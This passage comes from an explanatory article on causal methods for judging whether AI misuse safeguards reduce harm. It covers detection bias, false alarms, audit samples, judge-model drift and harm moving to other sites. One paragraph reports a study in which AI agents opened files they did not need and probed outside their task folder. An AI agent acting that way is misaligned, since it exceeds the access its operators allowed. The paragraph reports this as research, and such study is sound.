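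An analyst can check whether users are choosing their side of the threshold by counting the accounts just below and just above it. Finding 150 below and 100 above suggests that they are. Even counts are reassuring but don't rule it out, since only a few users may be avoiding the threshold, or they may be stopping well short of it. Oldenburg and colleagues expect the design to work when the score contains random measurement error, because people then can't control exactly where they land. A hidden classifier score is therefore safer to use than a threshold that users can count towards, such as a third warning.

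Staff overrides are less of a problem, since the fuzzy version of the design allows for them. But this version requires that crossing the threshold affect later harm only through the safeguard. If a score of 50 also sends the account to a human reviewer, who may warn the user or call the police, the drop at 50 measures the combined effect of the safeguard and the review. The design also assumes that crossing the threshold never makes an account less likely to get the safeguard. This assumption could fail if reviewers look only at accounts over the limit and exempt some that an automatic system would have restricted if their scores had been lower.

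Overrides can fill the gap in the g-formula if staff spared flagged accounts for reasons unrelated to future harm, or recorded their reasons. Each spared account shows how much harm a flagged account does with the safeguard off, which the rule would otherwise have hidden. Suppose instead that staff spared the few flagged accounts that looked harmless, and that these averaged 8 cases. An analyst who took 8 as the value of *x* would estimate average harm under never on at 1.6 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4. This is less than the 7.6 from starting off and following the rule, so the safeguard would seem to cause harm.

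### Small changes in how often the safeguard comes on

Another way to avoid empty rows is to ask about a small change from current practice. A *modified treatment policy* takes the treatment each case would have received anyway and alters it by a set amount. Koo and colleagues give the example of cutting everyone's exposure to a pollutant by the same proportion. A developer could ask what would happen if it cut every account's daily image allowance by a tenth. To answer from the log, it would need accounts with similar records but somewhat different allowances. If a rule ties each allowance exactly to the account's record, the log will contain no account that gets 18 images a day but has the same record as one that gets 20.

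For a safeguard that is either on or off, the change can be to its probability. In an *incremental intervention*, which Koo and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Kennedy, the analyst multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. A probability *p* becomes

δ*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + δ*p*).

In the original two-period example, where staff used some discretion, doubling the odds of getting the safeguard in the second month raises the chance from 90% to 94.7% for flagged accounts and from 20% to 33.3% for unflagged ones. If the company leaves its first decision unchanged, average later harm falls by 0.35 cases per account, from 6.56 to 6.21. This estimate is much steadier than the never-on estimate. The single account with 40 extra cases would raise the never-on estimate by 0.8 but change this reduction only from 0.35 to 0.37.

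The method doesn't need the usual form of overlap, but it can't measure a safeguard's effect when an exact rule decides whether the safeguard is used. The probability of using it is then always 0 or 1, and the formula leaves those values unchanged whatever the value of δ. Doubling the odds of the second decision therefore changes nothing, and the estimated effect is zero even if the safeguard works well. Even when the method works, it answers a narrower question. Koo and colleagues caution that redefining the intervention changes the scientific question, and a reduction of 0.35 from using a safeguard slightly more often doesn't show how much harm it prevents altogether.

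Under an exact rule, the company can instead ask what would happen if it moved the threshold slightly. If the safeguard prevents 6 cases per account at a limit of 50, and 100 accounts score 48 or 49, lowering the limit to 48 should prevent about 600 cases. But this assumes that users' scores don't change in response. If the 50 determined users were also just below the limit, the company would see 150 accounts there and an apparent effect of 10 cases per account, so it would expect to prevent 1,500 cases. If those 50 users then moved down to 47, the lower limit would prevent only the original 600.

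Staff discretion makes it possible to estimate the effects of incremental interventions, because without it the probability of switching on a safeguard would always be 0 or 1. But it also means analysts again need to know why staff acted as they did.

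## When the safeguard changes what the log records

The two-period example assumed that every case of harm is logged. In practice, some cases go unlogged, and a safeguard can change how many. For instance, closer monitoring finds more harm, while users who run into a filter may learn to phrase requests in ways that nobody notices. Comparing logged rates then mixes the safeguard's effect on harm with its effect on detection.

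If a log contains no false alarms, the logged harm rate equals the true harm rate multiplied by the detection rate. Dividing the rate after the safeguard by the rate before it gives

(logged rate after ÷ logged rate before) = (true rate after ÷ true rate before) × (detection rate after ÷ detection rate before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts harmful events from 1,000 a month to 500 while use stays the same. The safeguard includes closer monitoring, which raises the detection rate from 20% to 50%. Logged events then rise from 200 a month to 250 (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25), so a safeguard that halved harm seems to have raised it by a quarter. If the company follows a threshold rule with a limit of 220 logged events, it will also keep the safeguard on, or tighten it, because the log now includes harm that would previously have gone undetected.

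The error can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a filter blocks familiar wordings and half of the harmful requests reappear in new wordings. There are still 1,000 harmful events a month, but the company's classifier detects only 2% of the 500 reworded ones, compared with 20% of the rest. The number of logged events falls from 200 to 110, which looks like a 45% reduction in harm.

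An analyst who knows the detection rates only roughly can still use the formula. If detection in the first example was between 20% and 30% before the safeguard and between 40% and 60% after it, the true ratio lies between 1.25 × 20/60 = 0.42 and 1.25 × 30/40 = 0.94. Harm therefore fell by between 6% and 58%, even though logged harm rose.

A real log grew in this way in 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)* page. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes Bloomberg's finding that the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of that year came from scanning its AI training data for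 known abuse images. Amazon said that none involved AI-generated material. It had also set the scan to flag doubtful matches, so a high percentage were false positives.

The scan was a safeguard meant to keep abuse images out of training data. But NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box for many different situations, and for months newspapers and politicians took the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. The 400,000 or so reports from other sources in 2025 were still about six times the 2024 total. Some of that increase may reflect real harm, but the totals alone can't show how much.

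### Self-driving cars in two different logs

In a database built from press reports, the detection rate depends on what journalists cover. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used self-driving cars to check how much this matters, because California keeps a second record of them. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

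The AI Incident Database recorded 75 incidents involving these cars from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months. From 2019 on, its monthly counts correlated at only 0.12 with California's collision reports. Allowing two months for press coverage to appear raised this to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

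They then used the press-based database to examine 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each event, they compared the average level of incidents in the six months before and the six months after, measured in standard deviations. They published these results for seven of the events:

| Event | Month | Change |
|---|---|---|
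| Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First policy from the federal road safety agency | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second policy from the same agency | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal crash of an Uber test car | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo starts driverless service in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |
| Cruise pauses operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

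None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of the eight events that Abraham and colleagues expected to reduce incidents, incidents fell after three and rose after four. Of the nine they expected to increase incidents, incidents rose after three and fell after four. They suggest that companies respond to crashes so quickly that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. But each test compared six small monthly counts with six others, and even a rise of 1.97 standard deviations was not significant, so the tests are too weak to show that the events had no effect.

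Uber's crash and its suspension of testing happened in the same month, so the analysis compared the same two periods for both and produced the same estimate. Taken alone, the estimate for the crash would suggest that a death on the road made later incidents rarer. No comparison of these monthly counts can separate the effects of the crash, the effects of the suspension and any regression to the mean. A developer that switches on a safeguard within days of a scandal has the same problem, because public attention and users' behaviour may change at the same time.

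Cruise paused its operations in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. The press-based database shows a rise of 0.37 standard deviations, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. In California's mandatory records, Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to near zero. The figures are not quite comparable because the database covers every company and its small rise could be due to chance. Still, an analyst with only the database would have missed a fall that was almost certain once the cars stopped driving.

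For the same reason, the fall doesn't show that Cruise's cars became safer. Safer cars would have fewer collisions per mile, and a company that has stopped driving has almost no miles from which to calculate that rate. Likewise, a developer that shuts down an image generator will see fewer harmful images, but it can't conclude that the remaining use has become less harmful.

The measure of use matters even more when nobody records use directly. Abraham and colleagues ran a similar analysis of deepfakes, using the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub as a stand-in for use. They found a significant fall of 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But deepfake incidents in the database averaged only about 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022. Since incidents did not become rarer, the estimated fall probably comes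 from the adjustments for software popularity and media attention.

### Blocked attempts and completed harm

A safeguard can also change what kind of event enters the log. In the earlier laboratory example, with 120 fraudulent requests per 100,000 conversations, the filter cuts completed cases from 60 to 12. If the company logs only completed cases, entries fall by 80%. If it also starts logging every request the filter blocks, the 108 blocked requests bring the total to 120, so entries double even though completed cases have fallen.

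Repeated attempts inflate the count further. A user who rewords a blocked request four times before giving up adds five entries without getting a fraudulent email. Counting users or tasks instead of requests reduces this problem, although some people will open several accounts.

NCMEC's figures for 2025 separate some attempts from completed harm. They include more than 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate abuse images by uploading a file and typing instructions, and more than 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed such images. If a company gets better at stopping attempts and reports each one, NCMEC's total will go up.

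Completed harm is the better outcome for judging a filter, but attempts are worth logging separately because they help explain why completed harm changed. If users still make 120 requests per 100,000 conversations, the fall from 60 cases to 12 comes from fewer requests succeeding. If requests have dropped too, some users may have given up because of the filter or lost interest for unrelated reasons. Companies often can't make this comparison because they began counting attempts only when they introduced the filter.

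"Completed" needs a definition as well. A chatbot may write a fraudulent email that nobody sends, or that is sent but fools nobody. A developer usually sees only what its model produced, so its log can show whether a safeguard reduced harmful outputs but not how many fewer people were harmed.

### False alarms when harm is rare

In the cases so far, the log missed some harm but never recorded harm that hadn't happened. Automated detectors also flag harmless conversations, and when harm is rare these false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The *sensitivity* of a detector is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

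Suppose a hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and 1 in 10,000 conversations on a platform is harmful. In a million conversations, the detector flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. If a safeguard then halves the number of harmful conversations, the detector flags 45 of them and still flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Total flags fall by only 4%, from about 1,090 to 1,045.

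A small change in specificity would outweigh this effect. An update that lowered specificity from 99.9% to 99.85% would add about 500 false alarms per million conversations, five times the number of harmful conversations before the safeguard.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes many harmless examples. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service and found no false positives in three categories of harm. But each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English examples, so the results were compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.2%, and at that rate only one flag in five would be correct. By a similar calculation, ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take roughly 3,700 harmless examples with no false positives.

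If the two error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. Let *p* be the share of conversations that the detector flags and θ the share that are truly harmful. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector finds and harmless ones that it gets wrong, so

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

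This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the two error rates from a set of examples with known correct labels. In the invented example, the formula recovers the true figures of 100 harmful conversations per million before the safeguard and 50 after it. But if the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.89% instead of the true 99.9%, the estimate for the first period becomes an impossible −11 per million.

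Measuring the fall as a difference instead of a percentage avoids part of the problem. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery that uses the same correction, shows that false alarms cancel out of the difference if both groups have the same error rates. The difference in flags is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that is 50 × 0.899, or about 45 per million, which is close to the true difference, even though the 4% fall is not close to the true percentage. The company would need a lot of data to detect this difference, because with a million conversations in each period, chance alone typically changes the number of flags by about 46.

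The error rates may also differ between the periods. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two AI models on biology questions, using two other models as judges. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, that model appeared 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The correction reversed the result because the judges made far more mistakes on one model's answers.

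The periods before and after a safeguard can differ in the same way as Fiedler's two models. Once a company has a filter, the remaining harmful conversations are those that got past it, and a classifier may also be worse at recognising them. Human reviewers therefore need to label examples from both periods so that each can be corrected separately. In Fiedler's biology test, however, separate corrections produced intervals too wide to be useful.

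No formula can correct for a detector that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check how other AI agents handle transactions, points out that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge does not show how common the problems are.

### An audit sample outside the enforcement system

A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring harm separately from the system that enforces its rules. It can draw a random sample of conversations from before and after the safeguard, including unflagged ones, and score them all with one unchanged detector. The count then won't rise just because closer monitoring sends more conversations to staff. The company has to start keeping the sample before harm rises, or it will have nothing to compare with.

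Pinterest runs a system of this kind for images and other posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Every day, Pinterest draws a sample of posts and has an AI model label them. The models that enforce its rules help choose which posts to sample but do not label them, so the estimates stay comparable when the company changes its enforcement thresholds. Dobi and colleagues report that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

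Simple random samples are inefficient when harm is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 10 harmful conversations. If a safeguard halved that rate, a new sample of the same size would contain about 5, but chance could easily produce that difference. Pinterest samples risky posts more often and weights them less to compensate, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much in the estimate. In three policy areas, this made violating posts 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than when Pinterest sampled by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

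The AI labels contain errors too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it marks will be false alarms. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence.

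If users reword their requests after a safeguard is switched on, an audit needs a detector that can recognise the new wordings, or enough human review of unflagged conversations to find out how many the detector misses. In the example of the reworded requests, the company used the same classifier throughout, and an audit with that classifier would show the same false fall of 45%.

### When the detector is replaced

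It is hard to keep a detector unchanged when it is an AI model, because providers regularly replace their models. A company can't assume that the new version will be stricter or more accurate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly so on a broader set of proposals. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

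Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have shifted but their order is the same, the company can adjust the new scores to match the old ones. If the order has changed, it has to score the old cases again. If the new version barely distinguishes between cases, the company should not use it for that task. They propose that the company run a test of about 200 calls to the model before switching, to find out which of these changes has happened. The test has to use the kind of material the company scores, since the version of Mistral Small that failed on research proposals could still tell good computer code from bad.

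Providers may also change a model without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect this, in which the current judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. Since neither the examples nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. In tests, this method detected an unannounced change of model in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effect of stricter instructions to the judge in 110 out of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test each time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

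The company can't use a fixed set to learn whether users have found wordings the judge misses, but it can use the set to decide when to rescore its stored audit samples. If the old version of the detector is no longer available, the company can score the samples from both periods with the new one. The comparison is fair as long as the new version works equally well on both.

### The rate that staff saw and the rate that matters

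Even after a company corrects its records, an analyst using the g-formula should not use the corrected figures everywhere, because the method uses past harm to account for the staff's decisions and later harm as the outcome. Staff acted on the log they had at the time, including its errors, so the analyst needs the original figures to model their decisions. For the outcome, the analyst needs the true harm rate, or the best available estimate of it.

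In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 accounts are dangerous and average 20 later cases each, while the other 600 are harmless and average 4. The safeguard has no effect. An old classifier flags 80% of the dangerous accounts and 20% of the harmless ones, and staff put the safeguard on 90% of flagged accounts and 20% of unflagged ones. An analyst who compares accounts with the same original flag correctly finds no effect.

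Suppose the company later runs a better classifier on the same records, which flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and only 10% of the harmless ones, and the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If the analyst now adjusts for the new flags instead of the old ones, the useless safeguard seems to add about 2.7 cases per account. This happens because the old flags influenced where staff put the safeguard, so among accounts with the same new flag, those with the safeguard are more likely to be dangerous.

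Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, set out a similar rule for experiments that use AI to turn notes or conversations into variables. Analysts have to keep any information that affected who got the treatment, even if a newer variable predicts the outcome better. They should not use measures of the outcome to describe the situation before treatment. Fujita and Hattori also treat the output of an updated model as a new version of the variable. When developers update a classifier, they should therefore save the scores that staff saw and the version that produced them, instead of overwriting the old scores.

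The outcome, by contrast, needs to be corrected for detection. In the original two-period example, accounts average 3.6 cases if the safeguard is always on and 13.6 if it is never on, so the safeguard reduces cases by 74%. Suppose the flags stay the same, but the log now records 50% of later cases from accounts with the safeguard in the second month and 20% of those from accounts without it. The g-formula would then give an average of 1.8 logged cases for always on and 2.72 for never on, a reduction of only 34%. Dividing each figure by its detection rate restores the true averages. The company could estimate these rates by auditing a random sample of accounts from each row of the table, since detection may depend on an account's flag as well as its safeguard.

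## Adapting the method to one platform, connected users and attackers who adjust

The two-period example had a thousand separate accounts, a safeguard that never changed and users who never learned to get around it. A filter on a public chatbot meets none of these conditions. It covers every user at once, so the company has one history to study instead of a thousand. People it stops may carry on from another account or another site. Some users find wordings that get past it, so its effect fades. The company also keeps updating the filter and often introduces other safeguards in the same week. Analysts can adapt the g-formula to each of these problems, but each adaptation needs extra assumptions or records.

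### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have applied the g-formula to logs of AI misuse. Developers hold most of the data, and Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) note in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that these data remain proprietary. They recommend the g-formula and marginal structural models for a different question, how AI use affects people's health. For example, they outline but don't carry out a study of whether a year of chatbot use leads to depression in teenagers. The only data they analyse come from a survey of 1,163 US adults about their AI use.

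Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied AI agents the way epidemiologists study people, following 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The instructions for each task named the files it needed, but the task folder also contained files it didn't need. Jiang and Colditz recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened an unneeded file and "probing" when it went outside the folder, for instance to search the system. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing later in that task were about twice as high (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, they estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events (5% to 38%).

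That quarter may differ from the effect of a safeguard that locks the unneeded files. No agent in the study faced such a lock, and one that did might start looking elsewhere sooner. The agents also kept notes from task to task, so probing in one task could influence both curiosity and probing in the next. The analysis used ordinary regression and did not adjust for earlier probing.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the feedback between harm and safeguards. A moderator checks the state of a platform, chooses an intervention, and sees how the platform changes before choosing again. The size of each intervention's effect is an input based on earlier research, but an analyst with a real log would have to estimate it.

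### One history instead of a thousand

With a thousand accounts, an analyst can average over accounts. With one platform, the analyst has to average over weeks, using a model of how each week leads to the next. The model predicts this week's harm from last week's harm, the safeguard, the amount of traffic, the version of the AI model in use and public attention, which the analyst might measure by counting news stories. The procedure has five steps:

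1. Fit the model of weekly harm to the log. Fit similar models for traffic and public attention, since both may respond to earlier harm and to the safeguard.
2. Start from the real first week. Draw the next week's traffic and attention from the models, set the safeguard as the strategy requires, and draw the harm that follows. Continue in this way until the period ends.
3. Repeat the simulation thousands of times and average the harm.
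4. Do the same for a second strategy and subtract one average from the other.
5. To measure uncertainty, cut the log into blocks of several consecutive weeks. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they make up a log of the original length, then go through steps 1 to 4 again. After a thousand such rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval.

The last step draws blocks of weeks because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. Drawing single weeks would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. The first week of each block should keep the previous week's figures from the real log, not take them from the block drawn before it. The interval is still rough, because a year of data contains only six or seven eight-week blocks.

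Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted model is

harm this week = 20 + 0.6 × harm last week − 15 (if the filter is on) + chance,

where harm is the number of logged cases per 100,000 conversations, and traffic, attention and the AI model stay the same. Last week's harm matters because users pass on methods that worked. Starting from a week with 60 cases, the averages are:

| Week | Filter off | Filter on | Difference |
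|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 51.3 | 18.7 | 32.6 |

The difference grows because each week with the filter reduces the amount of successful misuse that users can copy, and it eventually levels off at 37.5. An analyst who reported only the 15 from the fitted model would miss the filter's effect through last week's harm, much as ordinary adjustment gave 5.2 instead of 10.0 in the two-period example. The analyst can calculate these averages by hand for "always on" and "never on", but needs the simulation for a threshold rule that switches the filter on after any week above 50, because how often the rate passes 50 depends on chance.

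The log must also include enough occasions when the filter was switched on or off. If the company turned the filter on once, in June, and left it on, only the analyst's assumptions about the background trend can separate the filter's effect from everything else that changed from June onwards.

### What a single series could show about COVID-19

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulties in 2020, when rising deaths led people to stay at home and staying at home then reduced deaths. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in the Time of Covid-19*, estimated how many people would have died in each US state if residents had moved around less. They analysed each state separately to avoid confusing the effect of mobility with other differences between states, which left them with about 40 weekly observations per state. They describe this choice as a trade-off, because it avoids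 assuming that states are independent but requires stronger assumptions about how one week leads to the next.

Their marginal structural model was

average log deaths in week *t* = trend(*t*) + β × (total time at home up to four weeks earlier),

where the trend stands for the epidemic's own course and four weeks is roughly the time from infection to death. In most states β was negative, so more time at home meant fewer deaths. In one scenario, people went back to normal at half the speed after the first peak in staying at home. Many states would then have had less than half as many deaths, though for New York the interval included no effect.

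The size of β depended heavily on the trend. When Bonvini and colleagues pooled the states as a check, β was −5.20 with the simplest of the four trends they tried and −2.83 with the most flexible. Another team, using a different measure of mobility and a model of cases, got a much smaller effect, and Bonvini and colleagues could not explain the difference. *Evaluating shifts in mobility and COVID-19 case rates in U.S. counties* (2021) found no general link between mobility and later case rates after adjusting for many confounders. A company with a year of weekly data should expect similar disagreements and should report its estimate under several plausible trends.

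Bong, Ventura and Wasserman (2024), in *Causal Inference Using Augmented Epidemic Models*, warn against fitting a model of weekly events by the usual methods (maximum likelihood or Bayesian estimation) and then simulating from it, as the five steps do if the analyst takes no further care. This can lead to the g-null paradox, in which the fitted model shows an effect even when the safeguard has none. An unrecorded cause can create a false link between a safeguard and later harm, as in the example of the unseen attack campaign, and a simple model has too few parameters to represent both that link and a zero effect. More data doesn't help. The problem disappears if every equation in the model is linear, as in the invented example, but few realistic models of spreading misuse are linear.

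Bong and colleagues recommend using the same simulation for a different purpose. The analyst treats it as a marginal structural model, which gives the average harm ψ that would follow from any history of the safeguard, and chooses the model's parameters so that

Σ *h*ₜ × *W*ₜ × (*Y*ₜ − ψₜ) = 0.

Here *Y*ₜ is the harm in week *t*, ψₜ is the average harm the model gives for the safeguard history up to that week, *h*ₜ is a set of simple functions of that history, one for each parameter, and *W*ₜ is the stabilised weight. As before, the weight comes from a model of the company's decisions. But it is a product of weekly ratios over all the weeks so far, so it can become extreme. A ratio of 1.1 each week multiplies to 142 over a year. Bong and colleagues add that causal inference may be infeasible with a short series.

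### When a new model changes the rules

Both ways of fitting the model assume that its relations stay the same over time. In the invented example, the values 20, 0.6 and 15 must stay the same in every week of the log. Bonvini and colleagues made a similar assumption and noted that they couldn't check it without making further assumptions. They also warned that new variants of the virus could change the effect of mobility.

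A new AI model can have the same result as a new variant. If it writes more convincing fraudulent emails, the 20 goes up. If it refuses more requests itself, the filter has fewer to stop, and the 15 goes down. Parikh and colleagues count model updates among the features that make AI harder to study than older exposures. An analyst can estimate a separate filter effect for each model version, but a company that releases four models a year has about 13 weeks of data for each.

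*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024), which concerns trials on a single patient, suggests testing whether outcomes under the same treatment change over time. A company with unfiltered weeks both before and after a release could run a similar partial check by comparing the model's prediction errors in the two periods. A clear shift would show that the old relations no longer hold.

The company can make a weaker assumption if it asks a narrower question. *Robust Estimation of Data-Dependent Causal Effects based on Observing a Single Time-Series* (2018) estimates the average effect of each period's treatment on the outcome that follows, in the circumstances that occurred. This still requires the rules for decisions and outcomes to stay the same, but conditions such as traffic can change in any way. If the effect changes, an analyst can still define its average over the weeks in the log,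 as *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects* (2025) does. That average fairly describes last year's effect but may poorly predict the effect for the next model.

### Comparing platforms at the same stage

A company with several chatbots can use one as a comparison for another, usually with difference-in-differences. This method gives wrong answers when misuse spreads from user to user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse doubles every week on two chatbots, one with 100 cases a week and the other with 10. The company puts a useless safeguard on the first. A week later, weekly cases have risen by 100 on the first and 10 on the second, so the safeguard seems to have caused 90 extra cases. Comparing percentage growth would correctly show no effect that week. But once most of the people who want to use a trick have learned it, growth slows on the first chatbot while it continues on the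 second, and the useless safeguard starts to look effective.

In *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic*, Callaway and Li (2021) prove that difference-in-differences can be biased under the standard model of an epidemic. In that model, the expected number of new infections is the infection rate × the share of people infected × the number still susceptible. Two places at different stages of an outbreak would therefore have different numbers of new cases even without a policy, and subtracting the change in one place from the change in the other doesn't remove that difference. In simulations of a policy with no effect, difference-in-differences estimated an effect of about −3 cases per location when the outbreak began earlier in places with the policy, and about +3 when it began later.

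They then examined the stay-at-home orders that US states issued in spring 2020. Cases were already climbing in the states that acted first. On March 21, these states had 115 cases per million people, and the states that never issued an order had 52. By April 11, the figures were 2,743 and 807. Cases therefore rose by about 1,870 per million more in the states that acted first, which would suggest that the orders increased infections. Two of four standard regressions also suggested an increase, while another suggested a large reduction. Data from before the orders gave little reason to prefer one regression over another.

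Callaway and Li instead compared places that were at the same stage just before the policy. They matched states on recent cases, earlier cases, testing, population and region. They had to drop 14 states, including New York and California, because no state without an order was similar enough. For the rest, they found small reductions that were not statistically significant. This result is less dramatic than the others but much more believable, although it does not apply to the states with the worst early outbreaks.

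A developer could match chatbots the same way, on the current level of misuse, its recent growth and how long users have known the trick. The method still fails if misuse spreads faster on one chatbot for reasons nobody has recorded. It also assumes that a safeguard on one chatbot doesn't affect harm on the other.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

That last assumption rules out interference, but people who misuse AI have an obvious reason to move to accounts without the safeguard. In an invented example, a company divides its accounts into two groups, each of which makes 100 harmful requests a week. It puts a safeguard on the first group, whose requests fall by 60 to 40. Of those 60 requests, 30 move to the second group, which now makes 130. Comparing 40 with 130 suggests that the safeguard cuts harm by 69%, but the platform's total has fallen only from 200 to 170, or 15%.

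Neither figure shows what would happen if the company protected everyone. The people behind the 30 requests might give up, which would cut the total by 60%, to 80. Or they might try harder to get past the safeguard, or move to another company's chatbot. The log can't show which they would do, because these people always had an unprotected group to move to.

If the requests moved because the same people opened new accounts, the company can link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, and count each person's harm across all of them. By this count, people who started in the protected group make 40 + 30 = 70 requests, compared with 100 for the others. The safeguard cut the protected group's harm by 30%, and since that group is half of the total, this matches the 15% fall for the platform. If the company links only half of the moved requests to the people who made them, it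 compares 55 with 115 and overestimates the cut at 52%.

Grouping by actor doesn't help when different people influence each other. Someone whose request fails may ask in a forum and learn a wording that everyone there starts to use. This influence can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. In the Facebook study of deleted comments, other people in short threads behaved better after a deletion, so comparing them with the person whose comment was deleted would have hidden part of the benefit. The company can instead treat a whole community as the unit. If users everywhere are connected, it can use the whole platform, but then it has only a single history again.

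### Deepfake forums after a shutdown

Even a platform-wide total misses harm that moves to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for such displacement after two events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider cut it off.

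The study followed three other sites, 4chan and two it doesn't name, for 48 weeks. For each site, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections. They chose weights that made the average closely track the deepfake section before the events, then used the average to estimate what would have happened in that section without the events. To judge whether a gap between the section and its synthetic control could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis, treating each of the other sections in turn as the affected one. A *p*-value of 0.037 means the deepfake section had the most extreme of 27 results.

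| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the events | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
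| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The lowest possible value for 4chan is 0.100, because only ten sections were available. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section and found that 86% asked for deepfakes. They conclude that the law and the shutdown mostly moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it.

The evidence against suppression on these three sites is fairly strong, but the evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes is weaker, since the study did not track individuals. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or roughly 130 a week over its seven years, and the gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. Better image generators could explain part of the growth, since they would increase deepfake posts without affecting the other sections that make up the synthetic control. On Website B, where users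 choose their own tags, some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated".

The timing also makes the cause of the increase uncertain. Activity on Website A began to rise above its expected level in mid-March, before either event but around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis back to that deadline and found an average gap of 763 posts a week, much the same as before, so the increase does not depend on the choice of date. Counting posts only on MrDeepfakes would have missed this increase and suggested that harm had fallen to zero.

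### Effects that fade

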